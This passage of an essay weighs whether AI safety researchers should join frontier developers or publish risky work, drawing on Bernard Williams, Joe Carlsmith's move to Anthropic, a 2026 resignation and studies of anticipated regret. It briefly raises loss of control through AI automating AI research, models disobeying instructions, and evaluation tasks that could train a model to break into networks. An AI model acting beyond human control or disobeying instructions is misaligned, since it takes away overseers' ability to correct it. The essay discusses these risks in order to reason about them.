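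If George comes to agree with the utilitarians, the charge adds little. His feelings are then only one man's discomfort from a belief he has given up.

The same objection applies to regret theory's penalty for expected regret. If a researcher simply expects to feel awful after joining a company, the penalty describes her well. But if she expects regret because she thinks the job is wrong, her regret rests on a moral judgement, and she should ask whether that judgement is correct. Williams later used the term agent-regret for what someone feels after causing harm, even without being at fault.

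Williams doesn't think integrity should always prevail, though. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to let nineteen go if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it. He gives no rule for separating the two cases, but he asks how much it matters that Jim's villagers are real people standing in front of him. A safety researcher may believe that far more lives are at stake than in Jim's case, but she can't see the people she might save, and she doesn't know whether taking the job would save them.

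### From weapons to AI safety

George would work on the weapons himself, whereas a safety researcher at a frontier developer might fully approve of her own work but oppose the company's main project. The closest match to George would be someone who takes a job making models more powerful to keep out a more eager engineer, and then works slowly.

Integrity could also favour taking the job. If a researcher has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI disaster and thinks she could do this best inside a company, the job fits her deepest commitment. Her refusal would be harder to defend on Williams's grounds than George's.

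She also has more options than George. Williams acknowledges that examples like his arbitrarily restrict the choices. A researcher who turns down a job at a developer may be able to work for a university, a charity or a government, so she needs to compare the job with the best of those. And she can rarely be as sure as George of what will happen if she refuses.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

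In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a decision of this kind in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, he was leaving to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He wrote that this might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. He thought his background suited the work and wanted to see up close how a frontier developer operates after years of writing about it from a distance.

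He also raised an objection to the work itself, which was that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He gave this some weight, but thought that even a model following its instructions could cause a catastrophe, and that the document would probably matter in ways he couldn't yet foresee.

Carlsmith thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in that, and wrote that everyone who works there "should face this fact directly". He believed nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company try to build it.

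He still thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A leading developer can study the newest models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thought these benefits outweighed what Anthropic added to the race. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he warned that this exercise could mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of counting on the company to do good things that would badly hurt its business.

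He didn't think his decision had to depend on that verdict. He wrote that a person who joins a harmful organisation should by default expect to strengthen whatever it is doing, but that one person's work can do enough good to outweigh this. He treated whether it is then morally permissible to join as a separate question, and didn't try to settle it in general. He relied instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knew, including Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, were right to work where they did. That is weak support, since most of us find it easier to approve of people we know and respect.

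Carlsmith said he would admit his mistake and leave if he came to think he shouldn't be there. He thought the most likely reason he would leave was finding more useful work elsewhere. He also thought parts of the AI safety community had been "overly purist" about safety work that might speed up capabilities, though he saw arguments on both sides.

### Objections to his decision

One commenter thought Carlsmith's post read like a complete case against working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion, and accused him of straining to justify the job. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. Questioning his motives can't settle that disagreement, because someone who badly wants a job can still have good reasons to take it.

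The same critic's better objection was that Carlsmith could oppose the whole race, for example by working for an international treaty as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere. He chose not to explain his thinking on this, so readers can't check what may be the most important comparison.

Other readers asked why Carlsmith would accept equity in the company, since his job might include saying that a model is unsafe, which could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and could bias his judgement. But he valued what the money could do for causes he might donate to and for his own freedom and family, so he planned to accept the equity for now and keep the question open. An Anthropic employee said his own equity hardly affected his decisions, and that his friends and his secure,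 high-status job probably biased him more. A reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

Equity in an AI developer gives researchers a reason to stay, while fear of having caused harm discourages them from working there. A researcher could at first be too afraid of regret to join a developer, then join and, a few years later, have too much money at stake to leave.

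### The case for staying out

In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares called advancing the most powerful AI systems "highly anti-social". He thought that if people built AI with general human-level abilities before they understood what they were doing, it would kill everyone. He therefore asked those who advance capabilities "directly and purposefully" to stop until people understand AI much better. He thought people would eventually need to build AI with those abilities, so he didn't ask for a permanent stop.

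In a comment, he explained his exception for the side effects of alignment work. He wouldn't always make the same trade-offs as alignment researchers, but his request applied only to people who directly and intentionally advance capabilities.

The exception makes the request more reasonable but also easier to evade. One reader objected that everyone who saw it would decide they were the exception. Soares had already acknowledged that some people who just want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment. Another reader agreed that the exception gave people an excuse but still expected the request to have a substantial effect.

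The request is also unclear about which jobs it covers. A job hunter asked whether he could build web pages for OpenAI, or work on infrastructure for a company that wasn't in the lead. A reply advised him to build products with existing AI and to avoid even those support jobs at any company advancing capabilities. This advice goes further than the request, because a web developer doesn't personally advance capabilities. Carlsmith's job also seems to fall outside the request.

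Critics of safety jobs at frontier developers also argue that these jobs can do harm even if the safety work is excellent, because employing respected safety researchers makes a company look responsible. This may persuade politicians that the company doesn't need strict rules, and it may attract idealistic engineers, some of whom will end up making the models more powerful. If the safety team has no power to stop a dangerous project, its main effect could be to make the project look safe.

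Carlsmith shared part of this worry, and he wrote his post partly so that people wouldn't take his move as a broader endorsement of Anthropic than he intended. Williams's George didn't have this problem because he was too obscure for his choice to influence anyone.

People who defend these jobs reply that insiders can find out what a company is doing, make their colleagues take the risks more seriously, and expose recklessness if they see it. Critics answer that few insiders ever expose anything. Both sides are guessing how much trust a safety team earns for its company and how often the team changes a decision, both of which are hard to measure. A researcher's own name probably adds little trust if she would be one of three hundred safety staff, but it could add a lot if she's famous or would lead the team.

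### "Someone else would do it"

George's older friend says that refusing won't make the laboratory go away. Safety researchers hear a similar argument, and how much it excuses depends on who would take the job instead. Suppose a company offers a researcher a job that would help safety but also speed up AI slightly. The numbers are invented:

| | Benefit to safety | Harm from faster AI | Net benefit |
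|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| The next candidate takes it | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If the company will fill the job either way, her counterfactual impact is 4 units. The 4 units of harm she would do aren't extra, because the other candidate would do slightly more. But by the same reasoning, she can take credit for only 3 of the 10 units of benefit. Someone who argues that the harm would happen anyway has to ask whether the good would too. Carlsmith had an answer, since he thought he was unusually well suited to the role.

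Now suppose she could do 5 units of good at a university. If the company would otherwise leave the job empty, she should join, because joining adds 6. If it would otherwise hire the next candidate, her work there adds only 4, which favors staying at the university. But taking the job also frees that candidate to do something else. If that is worth 2 units, joining adds 6 in total and is still the better choice.

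Unlike George, a real applicant rarely knows exactly who would take the job if she refused it. The claim that it would go to someone worse often comes from the person trying to hire her.

An accurate comparison doesn't excuse every choice. It still seems wrong for the arms trader to supply the dictator, even knowing that a competitor will do it otherwise. And as with the teams that could each develop the same technique, a company that could easily replace any one person who refused a role may not be able to replace a large group. If ninety out of a hundred qualified applicants refused, the company might have to wait, pay more or hire someone less able.

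Carlsmith considered a similar argument about whole companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better for itself by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if they all stopped. The argument is that Anthropic should stop because it would want every developer to do the same. Carlsmith replied that some developers say they will continue regardless, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't lead them to stop. This is a good reason to doubt that one company's withdrawal would end the race, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to join a company, because many of the other applicants may think much as she does.

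He also thought that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway. He distinguished this from a bad version of the argument, which adds a desire to be part of the action. Even the good version holds only if other developers would carry on, so anyone who relies on it has a strong reason to support agreements that would make everyone slow down together.

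### Leaving and staying in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake.

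Coxon had chosen Anthropic for its safety work, and he said he had found that work sincere in an interview relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.gr (*Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

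His posts also addressed the idea that someone else would build the technology anyway. In *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a translation of the thread in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, he says people at Anthropic understand the risks but think they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He thought nobody should try to rush alignment without extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He asked researchers at other companies whether they should shrug and say "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions.

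Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Two people who both thought AI might kill everyone made opposite choices, but the difference between their jobs could explain this even if their fear was the same. Pretraining research makes models more powerful, which is what Soares asked people to stop doing, while Hubinger's team works on alignment. Hubinger's reply also complicates the argument about legitimacy. He vouched for his employer's good intentions, but anyone reassured by the strong safety team he leads could also read him saying that the problem was unsolved.

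A company can usually replace one pretraining researcher, and Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his resignation alone wouldn't slow the race. He presented it as adding an insider's voice, and that voice was harder to replace than his work. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Someone who had turned down the job would probably have reached far fewer, although she also wouldn't have spent three years making models more powerful.

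Other employees pressed for restraint without leaving. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gathered 1,171 signatures from people at frontier developers, and the number later rose to 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace together.

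The letter didn't call for a slowdown yet, and the people who signed it didn't all agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one of them, Google employee Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

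The letter supports 307th's point that a warning carries more weight when people who build AI sign it. But it is weak evidence that safety staff can restrain an unwilling employer. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements from both companies supporting the idea of pacing, so signing probably took little courage.

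None of these people gave fear of regret as their reason. Omission bias alone would make insiders slow to resign, which could help explain why so many worried employees stay, but so could a belief that they do more good inside. The most relevant cases are researchers who turn down a job because they couldn't bear to have contributed to a disaster. They usually don't publish their reasons, so nobody knows how many there are.

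### Telling purity from a judgement of harm

Williams asks how much of a person's strong objection to killing people is an objection to those people being killed. A researcher who refuses a role can similarly ask whether she objects to dangerous AI or only to having helped build it.

Suppose she learns that the job will go to someone more reckless if she refuses. If she objects to the role only because of the harm it does, this should make her more willing to take it. If the news makes no difference, she is relying on something besides the expected harm. That could be a principle, such as the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, or a commitment like George's. Or she might mainly want a clean record.

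A commitment concerns something outside the person who holds it. If George cares about ending chemical warfare, he still has a reason to oppose it after he turns down the job, perhaps by campaigning for a ban. Someone who cares only about avoiding personal involvement has no further reason to act once she has refused. A researcher's actions after refusing a role are therefore some evidence of what she cared about, though illness, money or a confidentiality agreement could also keep her quiet.

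If a researcher refuses a role because she thinks it does harm, her judgement should also depend on the role's details. She should be able to describe changes that would lead her to accept, such as a team that can delay a release, or a promise from the company to share its safety methods with other companies. If no change would be enough, she may think the company would use her name to look responsible. She can check this by imagining doing the same work as an anonymous contractor, so that the company gained no reputation from her. If she would still refuse work that she believes would make everyone safer, she is refusing for some reason other than harm.

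People who accept a role should examine their reasons as closely as people who refuse one. A researcher who joins a company because other developers would carry on anyway should write down what would convince her that they were ready to stop, and what she would then ask her own company to do. She should do this before her equity is valuable enough to influence her answers.

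## When is anticipated regret a useful signal, and how can a researcher tell?

Anticipated regret is useful when it points to something a researcher can still check or fix before she decides. It is less reliable as a forecast of how bad she will feel, and even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that her choice was wrong. The evidence comes mostly from studies of gambling games, train passengers and health decisions, so applying it to safety research is an inference.

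### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper and a criminal uses it. She might wish the criminal had never found it, or she might wish she had asked a security expert to read it first. The decision justification theory in *Regret in Decision Making* (Connolly and Zeelenberg, 2002) separates these two parts of regret. The first comes from comparing the outcome with a better one, and the second is self-blame for having chosen badly.

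People can blame themselves for a decision without regretting how it turned out, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who drives home drunk may blame herself even if she arrives safely. Someone who follows her doctor's advice and suffers a rare side effect may wish she had refused the drug, yet not think she decided badly.

The difference also matters before a decision. If a researcher has already estimated the harm a paper could do, she learns little from expecting to feel bad about it. She may learn more from expecting to blame herself, because the blame concerns how she is deciding, which she can still change.

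Reb (2008), in *Regret Aversion and Decision Process Quality*, describes two sources of self-blame: choosing an option that is hard to defend, and choosing carelessly. In experiments he ran with Terry Connolly, people read about a mother deciding whether to vaccinate her young child. They expected her to feel less regret about a bad outcome if she had first talked to several doctors and friends and family.

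Other experiments fit the theory less well. In *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) ran two studies, each with 336 people, about a woman making an important career decision. Some participants read that she chose freely, and others read that circumstances forced her to give up the option she wanted. When she had no real choice, participants expected her to feel strong regret whether things turned out well or badly. Her responsibility for the decision and how well she could justify it didn't affect the regret they expected.

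Connolly had found something similar before he helped propose the theory. In *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan compared fictional people who had the same gains or losses, some through their own choice and some through an arbitrary process. Their five experiments challenged the idea that bad outcomes hurt mainly because people blame themselves.

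Strong regret doesn't always mean that someone decided badly. A researcher whose employer forbids her to publish may feel awful about it, but she has no mistake of her own to correct.

Self-blame can also be unfair. *Decision speed and choice regret* describes four studies in which people felt more regret when they chose from larger sets of options, because they felt they had rushed. The regret disappeared when the experimenters changed people's beliefs about choosing quickly. A researcher who thinks every serious decision takes months might blame herself for deciding in a week, even if she had checked everything that mattered.

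### Does thinking about regret make people more careful?

Reb tested this in five experiments with 234 students in total. In each, he reminded some participants that they might regret their decision and compared them with others who made the same decision without the reminder.

| Task | People | Extra time taken | Extra information gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four gambles | 49 | 25% | 20% (could be chance) |
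| Sample results from three unknown gambles, then choose | 18 | 25% | 35% |
| The same, for real money | 44 | 23% | 55% |
| Choose with no information to gather | 64 | 69% | none available |
| Choose one of two investment funds | 59 | 43% | 32% |

The investment task most resembles a real decision. Students could click on 14 facts about each fund before choosing. Some first answered three questions about how they would feel if they picked the worse fund, and some of these also read a warning about regret. Of the students who had thought about regret, 72% looked at every fact at least once, compared with 39% of the others. They put the extra effort into the funds' general details and past performance, not the charges, which hardly differed between the two funds.

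Reb measured care by the time people spent and the information they gathered, which doesn't show that they chose better. In the experiment with four gambles, the reminder arguably led people to choose worse. The riskier gambles had higher expected values, ranging from 4 for the safest to 10 for the riskiest. Of the people who expected to see only their own result, 73% chose one of the two riskier gambles, compared with 40% of those who expected to see every result. A cautious person might prefer the safer gambles anyway, but seeing more results doesn't change the odds.

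In the task with no information to gather, participants could check after each choice what the other options would have paid. People who had read that checking might lead to regret declined to do so after 26% of their choices, compared with 4% for the others. A researcher who reacted this way might think hard about withholding a paper and then avoid finding out whether she had been wrong.

The results for the repeated tasks are also less certain than they look. Reb seems to have counted each decision separately, although one person's decisions tend to be similar. In the smallest experiment, about 70 decisions came from only 18 people.

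Participants also needed only seconds to gather more information. Reb cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who argued in 1977 that some worry about regret makes people more vigilant but too much makes them delay or avoid the decision. He adds that we know very little about how much is too much.

Thinking about regret may also correct some errors better than others. In the decoy effect, for example, adding a poor third option changes which of two good options people prefer. Connolly and Reb, in *Regret aversion in reason-based choice*, report that a simple reminder of regret can eliminate this effect but works differently on related effects.

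### Do people predict their regret accurately?

A researcher who gives up useful work to avoid regret is relying on a forecast of her own feelings. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) tested such forecasts in four studies, three of them with subway passengers. Passengers expected to feel more regret if they missed a train narrowly than if they missed it by a wide margin, but those who narrowly missed it reported no more regret than the others. Students made a similar mistake about nearly winning a contest. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance" they don't need.

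Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, found the opposite. They noticed that losers in the earlier contest had received a consolation prize, which might have softened the loss, so they ran a similar game without one. Students arranged seven household products by price in two different ways and chose one arrangement to bet on for $10. Those who learned that their other arrangement had been correct rated their regret at an average of 146 on a scale from 0 to 225, while those who only imagined learning this predicted an average of 104.

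The students then played a card game in which drawing one bad card meant losing everything they had won. When offered an extra card, 78% of those who had experienced a narrow loss declined it, compared with 33% of those who had imagined one. This suggests that the difference in regret was not just a difference in how the two groups filled in the scale.

But 12 of the 30 students who experienced the narrow loss doubted that the games were fair or that they would receive any money. Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded these students, who reported much less regret, averaging 95. Including them would lower the average for a real narrow loss from 146 to about 125, which is much closer to what people had imagined.

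*Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports that people overestimated the regret they would feel when a negotiation unexpectedly failed, but slightly underestimated their regret when they received better coursework marks than expected. The paper advises people to discount the regret they anticipate.

That advice is reasonable for missed trains and small prizes, but a researcher can't safely reduce her expected regret over a disaster by a fixed amount. No known study has compared expected and actual regret in someone whose paper helped a criminal. The researcher can instead pay less attention to how strong her regret is and more to what it is about.

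There is some support for separating the emotional and cognitive parts of regret. *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) introduces a questionnaire that measures each part separately. The paper associates the emotional part with distress and the cognitive part with useful preparation. For a researcher, the useful part is probably the thought of what she should have done differently.

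### Regret and health decisions

Even inaccurate forecasts of regret can influence what people do. Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey (2016), in *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior*, combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants to measure how strongly anticipated regret correlated with people's intentions and behaviour.

| | Intentions to act | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting to regret acting | −0.45 | −0.28 |
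| Expecting to regret not acting | 0.52 | 0.29 |

People who expected to regret an action were less likely to take it, and people who expected to regret inaction were more likely to act. The correlation between anticipated regret and behaviour was modest, at 0.29, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Anticipated regret about inaction seemed slightly more closely linked to intentions than anticipated regret about action, but this difference could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference for behaviour.

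Ten studies, all about vaccination, measured anticipated regret for both vaccinating and not vaccinating. In nine of them, people expected to regret not vaccinating more, and the average gap across all ten was more than one standard deviation. This is the reverse of what the early experiments on omission bias might suggest. Brewer and colleagues think this is because refusing a vaccine often means defying medical advice, which leaves people more open to self-blame. People who refuse a vaccine, like the football coaches who kept a losing team, find it hard to defend doing nothing.

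Brewer and colleagues included only behaviours that medical guidelines or consensus recommend or discourage. Anticipated regret about ignoring good medical advice will often lead people to the right choice. Safety researchers have no such consensus about publishing, so a researcher's anticipated regret may reflect only the views of the colleagues she knows.

Expected regret about acting was less closely linked to intentions when the health consequences were more than a year away (−0.37, compared with −0.53 for sooner ones) and when they were less severe (−0.36, compared with −0.55 for more severe ones). Expected regret about inaction showed neither pattern. An AI disaster would be severe but might be years away, so we can't infer from these results how strongly fear of causing one would influence a researcher.

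Most of these studies can't show that anticipated regret changes behaviour. Someone may expect to regret missing a vaccination appointment because they already plan to get vaccinated. Experiments suggest that the effect is real but small. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) combined 38 studies of attempts to change how people expected a health choice to make them feel, and found that these attempts led to small but consistent changes in behaviour.

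Researchers could easily overestimate the effect of anticipated regret. *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)* describes an earlier trial in which three groups of women received invitations to cervical screening. Attendance was 21% among women who received only the invitation and 26% among those who also received a questionnaire. Adding two questions about regret to the questionnaire left attendance at 26%. Among women who returned the questionnaire, attendance was 44% without the regret questions and 65% with them. But women who answer questions about screening are probably already keener on it, so comparing everyone invited is fairer.

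Reviews of vaccination research have found a similar gap. *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect* lists nine studies that compared intentions with expected regret about not getting vaccinated. Eight found a link, but the only intervention study found that this regret had no significant effect on intentions. Two intervention studies in *Anticipated Affect That Encourages or Discourages Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* did find an effect.

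Anticipated regret therefore seems to influence people's choices somewhat, but that doesn't make it a reliable guide. One parent may vaccinate a child for fear of regretting the choice not to if the child catches the disease, while another may refuse for fear of regretting the vaccination if it causes side effects. If their children face the same risks, at least one of the parents is making a mistake.

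### Agent-regret

Regret can also be fitting when nobody has made a mistake. Bernard Williams's example of agent-regret is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel something a bystander won't, because he was the one driving. His friends will rightly tell him he isn't to blame, but Williams thinks we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

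The driver could have predicted before he set out that he would feel terrible if he killed someone. Any decent driver could predict the same, so this was no evidence that he should stay at home. Likewise, a researcher can't tell whether to publish a paper from the fact that she expects to feel terrible if someone misuses it, because that expectation only reflects what kind of person she is.

Agent-regret is mostly about what people do, so a researcher will probably expect to feel more of it after publishing a result than after withholding it. This could be true even if withholding the result would hurt far more people.

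Agent-regret may still reveal a value that a researcher has left out. Suppose she expects to feel that she owes something to anyone her paper harms, but in her estimate she only subtracted the number of people harmed from the number helped. If she thinks she would have a duty to the people harmed, she might still publish, but she can plan for that duty by setting aside time to fix the software and giving people a way to report misuse.

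### What the feeling is about

A researcher can test whether anticipated regret is a useful signal by completing the sentence "I would blame myself because..." and seeing whether the answer includes something she can do.

| Her answer | What it points to | What she can do first |
|---|---|---|
| "I never tried it on a current model" | An unchecked fact | Run the test |
| "I couldn't take it back" | An irreversible step | Release a small part, or show it to a few people |
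| "I promised my co-authors a say" | A broken commitment | Keep the promise, or ask them to release her from it |
| "I knew whom to ask and didn't" | A skipped consultation | Ask them |
| "My name would be on it" | Visibility | Nothing, unless the publicity would itself do harm |
| "People would be angry with me" | Blame | Find out whether they have a reason she has missed |

Anticipated regret is useful when it reminds a researcher of good reasons she would have even if she never felt regret, such as reasons to check a fact, keep a promise or consult an expert. If the regret is only about visibility or blame, she can learn little from it about whether her paper would do harm.

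Withholding research can have irreversible effects, just as publishing it can. If a company puts a dangerous model online for anyone to download because it lacked a good way to test it, nobody can recall the copies. Concern about irreversible harm may therefore be a reason to publish a testing method sooner.

### Five checks on one decision

The following checks put these ideas into practice. No known study has tested them on safety researchers, so nobody knows whether they improve decisions.

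Suppose a researcher has written 300 tasks that test whether an AI model can break into computer networks by itself. Companies and governments could use the tasks to find out which models need strong safeguards, but someone could also train a model on them to make it better at breaking in. She has published 30 as samples and is deciding whether to publish the other 270. The thought of publishing them makes her feel sick, and she is inclined to keep them private.

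#### Describe both regrets in equal detail

A researcher deciding whether to publish her tasks can already picture a gang training a model on them, a hospital losing its patient records, and a reporter calling her. Her fear of withholding them may be no more than a vague idea that someone might miss something.

She should write out that second story at the same length as the first. In it, a company uses an easier test, gets a reassuring result and releases its model without safeguards. The same gang then uses the model against the same hospital. She reads about the attack without knowing that her tasks would have revealed the danger.

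Petrova and colleagues found that regret depends on which alternatives stand out, which is one reason to do this. Feldman and Chen's experiment in *Regret-action effect* suggests another. They told 200 students in Hong Kong that John had considered changing an exam answer, but not what he decided. When the students read that he regretted his decision, 80% guessed he had changed the answer, compared with 51% when they read that he had no regrets. If the researcher tells colleagues that she is afraid of regret, they may likewise assume she means regret about publishing, and never ask about the alternative.

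This check fails if she mistakes detail for probability. Adding a hospital and a reporter makes a story more vivid but also less likely, because more things have to happen. After writing both stories, she should set the details aside and estimate the chance of each general kind of harm. She might put the chance of serious misuse at 2% and of a missed danger at 6%, even though the misuse story feels more real.

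#### Swap the act and the omission

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect status quo bias in debates about human enhancement. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something and also bad to reduce it, she needs to explain why the current level is best. For example, someone who objects to a safe drug that would make everyone slightly more intelligent probably doesn't want everyone to become slightly less intelligent either. Unless she can explain what is special about today's level, she may just prefer things as they are.

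In the researcher's case, the test applies to the number of public tasks. If she thinks publishing more than 30 would be harmful, she can ask whether it would be better to take some down. She may have a good reason to stop at 30, for example if that is enough to show what the evaluation measures but too few to train a model on. If she chose 30 because that many fitted on one page, she has no reason to think it is the right number.

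She can also swap the act and the omission by imagining that an assistant posted all 300 tasks by mistake and nobody has seen them yet. If she would leave them online, her reluctance to publish probably comes from having to do it herself.

The swap is much less reliable if people have already downloaded the tasks. Taking them down would achieve little, so she might sensibly leave them up even if posting them was a mistake. Because nobody can undo publication, a researcher with no omission bias could refuse to publish today and also see no point in deleting the tasks after a leak. This wouldn't refute Bostrom and Ord, because they ask for a reason to prefer the current position, and irreversibility can be one.

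She can remove this difference by imagining that both choices are final, so that either everyone gets the tasks today or nobody ever does. If she would then publish, she was holding back for option value. If she would still withhold them, the reason may be a sound estimate of harm, a principle against doing harm, or a bias, and she can't tell which from the swap.

#### Remove the audience

Next, she imagines that nobody will find out who wrote the tasks or who kept them private. Reb suggests that people who fear regret want to be able to justify a decision to themselves, while people who expect to answer for it want to be able to justify it to others. If her sick feeling disappears when she imagines being anonymous, she was mostly worried about other people's reactions. Suppose instead that it fades only a little and she still hates the idea of someone training a model on her tasks.

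This check can mislead her because anonymity may also change the consequences. Companies might ignore a test from an unknown source, so she has to imagine that they would use it just as much as one with her name on it. The check could also lead her to dismiss useful criticism. If five security experts would be angry with her for publishing, they may know about a danger she has missed. And since people are bad at predicting how they will feel about missing a train, they may also be bad at predicting how they would feel without an audience.

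#### Ask whether more inquiry would remove the regret

She thinks she would blame herself most for publishing without knowing whether a model would learn anything new from the tasks. She can find this out, so she asks two security experts to spend two weeks on the tasks, and trains a small model on them in an isolated laboratory to see whether it gets better at break-ins it hasn't practised.

Suppose a researcher and her colleagues find that 40 of their unpublished tasks contain tricks that aren't publicly known, while the other 230 only repeat what textbooks cover. She no longer expects to blame herself for releasing the 230. Her anticipated regret was useful because it led her to check.

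The same question can expose a bad reason for rushing. If her real regret would be that another team published first, nothing she learned about the safety of the tasks would ease it, and it is probably about credit.

This check fails when no amount of inquiry would remove the regret. However careful she is, she may still expect to feel agent-regret if someone misuses one of her tasks, so if she waits for that feeling to go away, she may never publish. She should decide beforehand how long to spend on the inquiry and which findings would change her mind.

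#### Set a date to review anything withheld

The researcher publishes the 230 tasks and gives the 40 dangerous ones to several companies and government testers under a confidentiality agreement. She writes down why she is keeping those 40 from the public, what would change her mind, and a date six months away when she will decide again. She might release them if models that anyone can download already pass them, because secrecy would then protect very little, or if security teams have fixed the weaknesses the tasks exploit.

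She may be tempted to skip the review, as some of Reb's participants chose not to see what they had missed. A colleague with no stake in the original decision could keep track of the date and lead the review.

The review will achieve little if the reviewers renew the secrecy every six months without looking at the reasons for it. It may also come too late to prevent harm. A company outside the agreement could release a dangerous model after two months, four months before the review, because it didn't have the 40 tasks.

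The researcher answers all five checks herself, so if she has already made up her mind, she can find an answer to each that suits her. She could ask a colleague who doesn't know which way she is leaning to go through the checks separately, then compare their answers before she decides.
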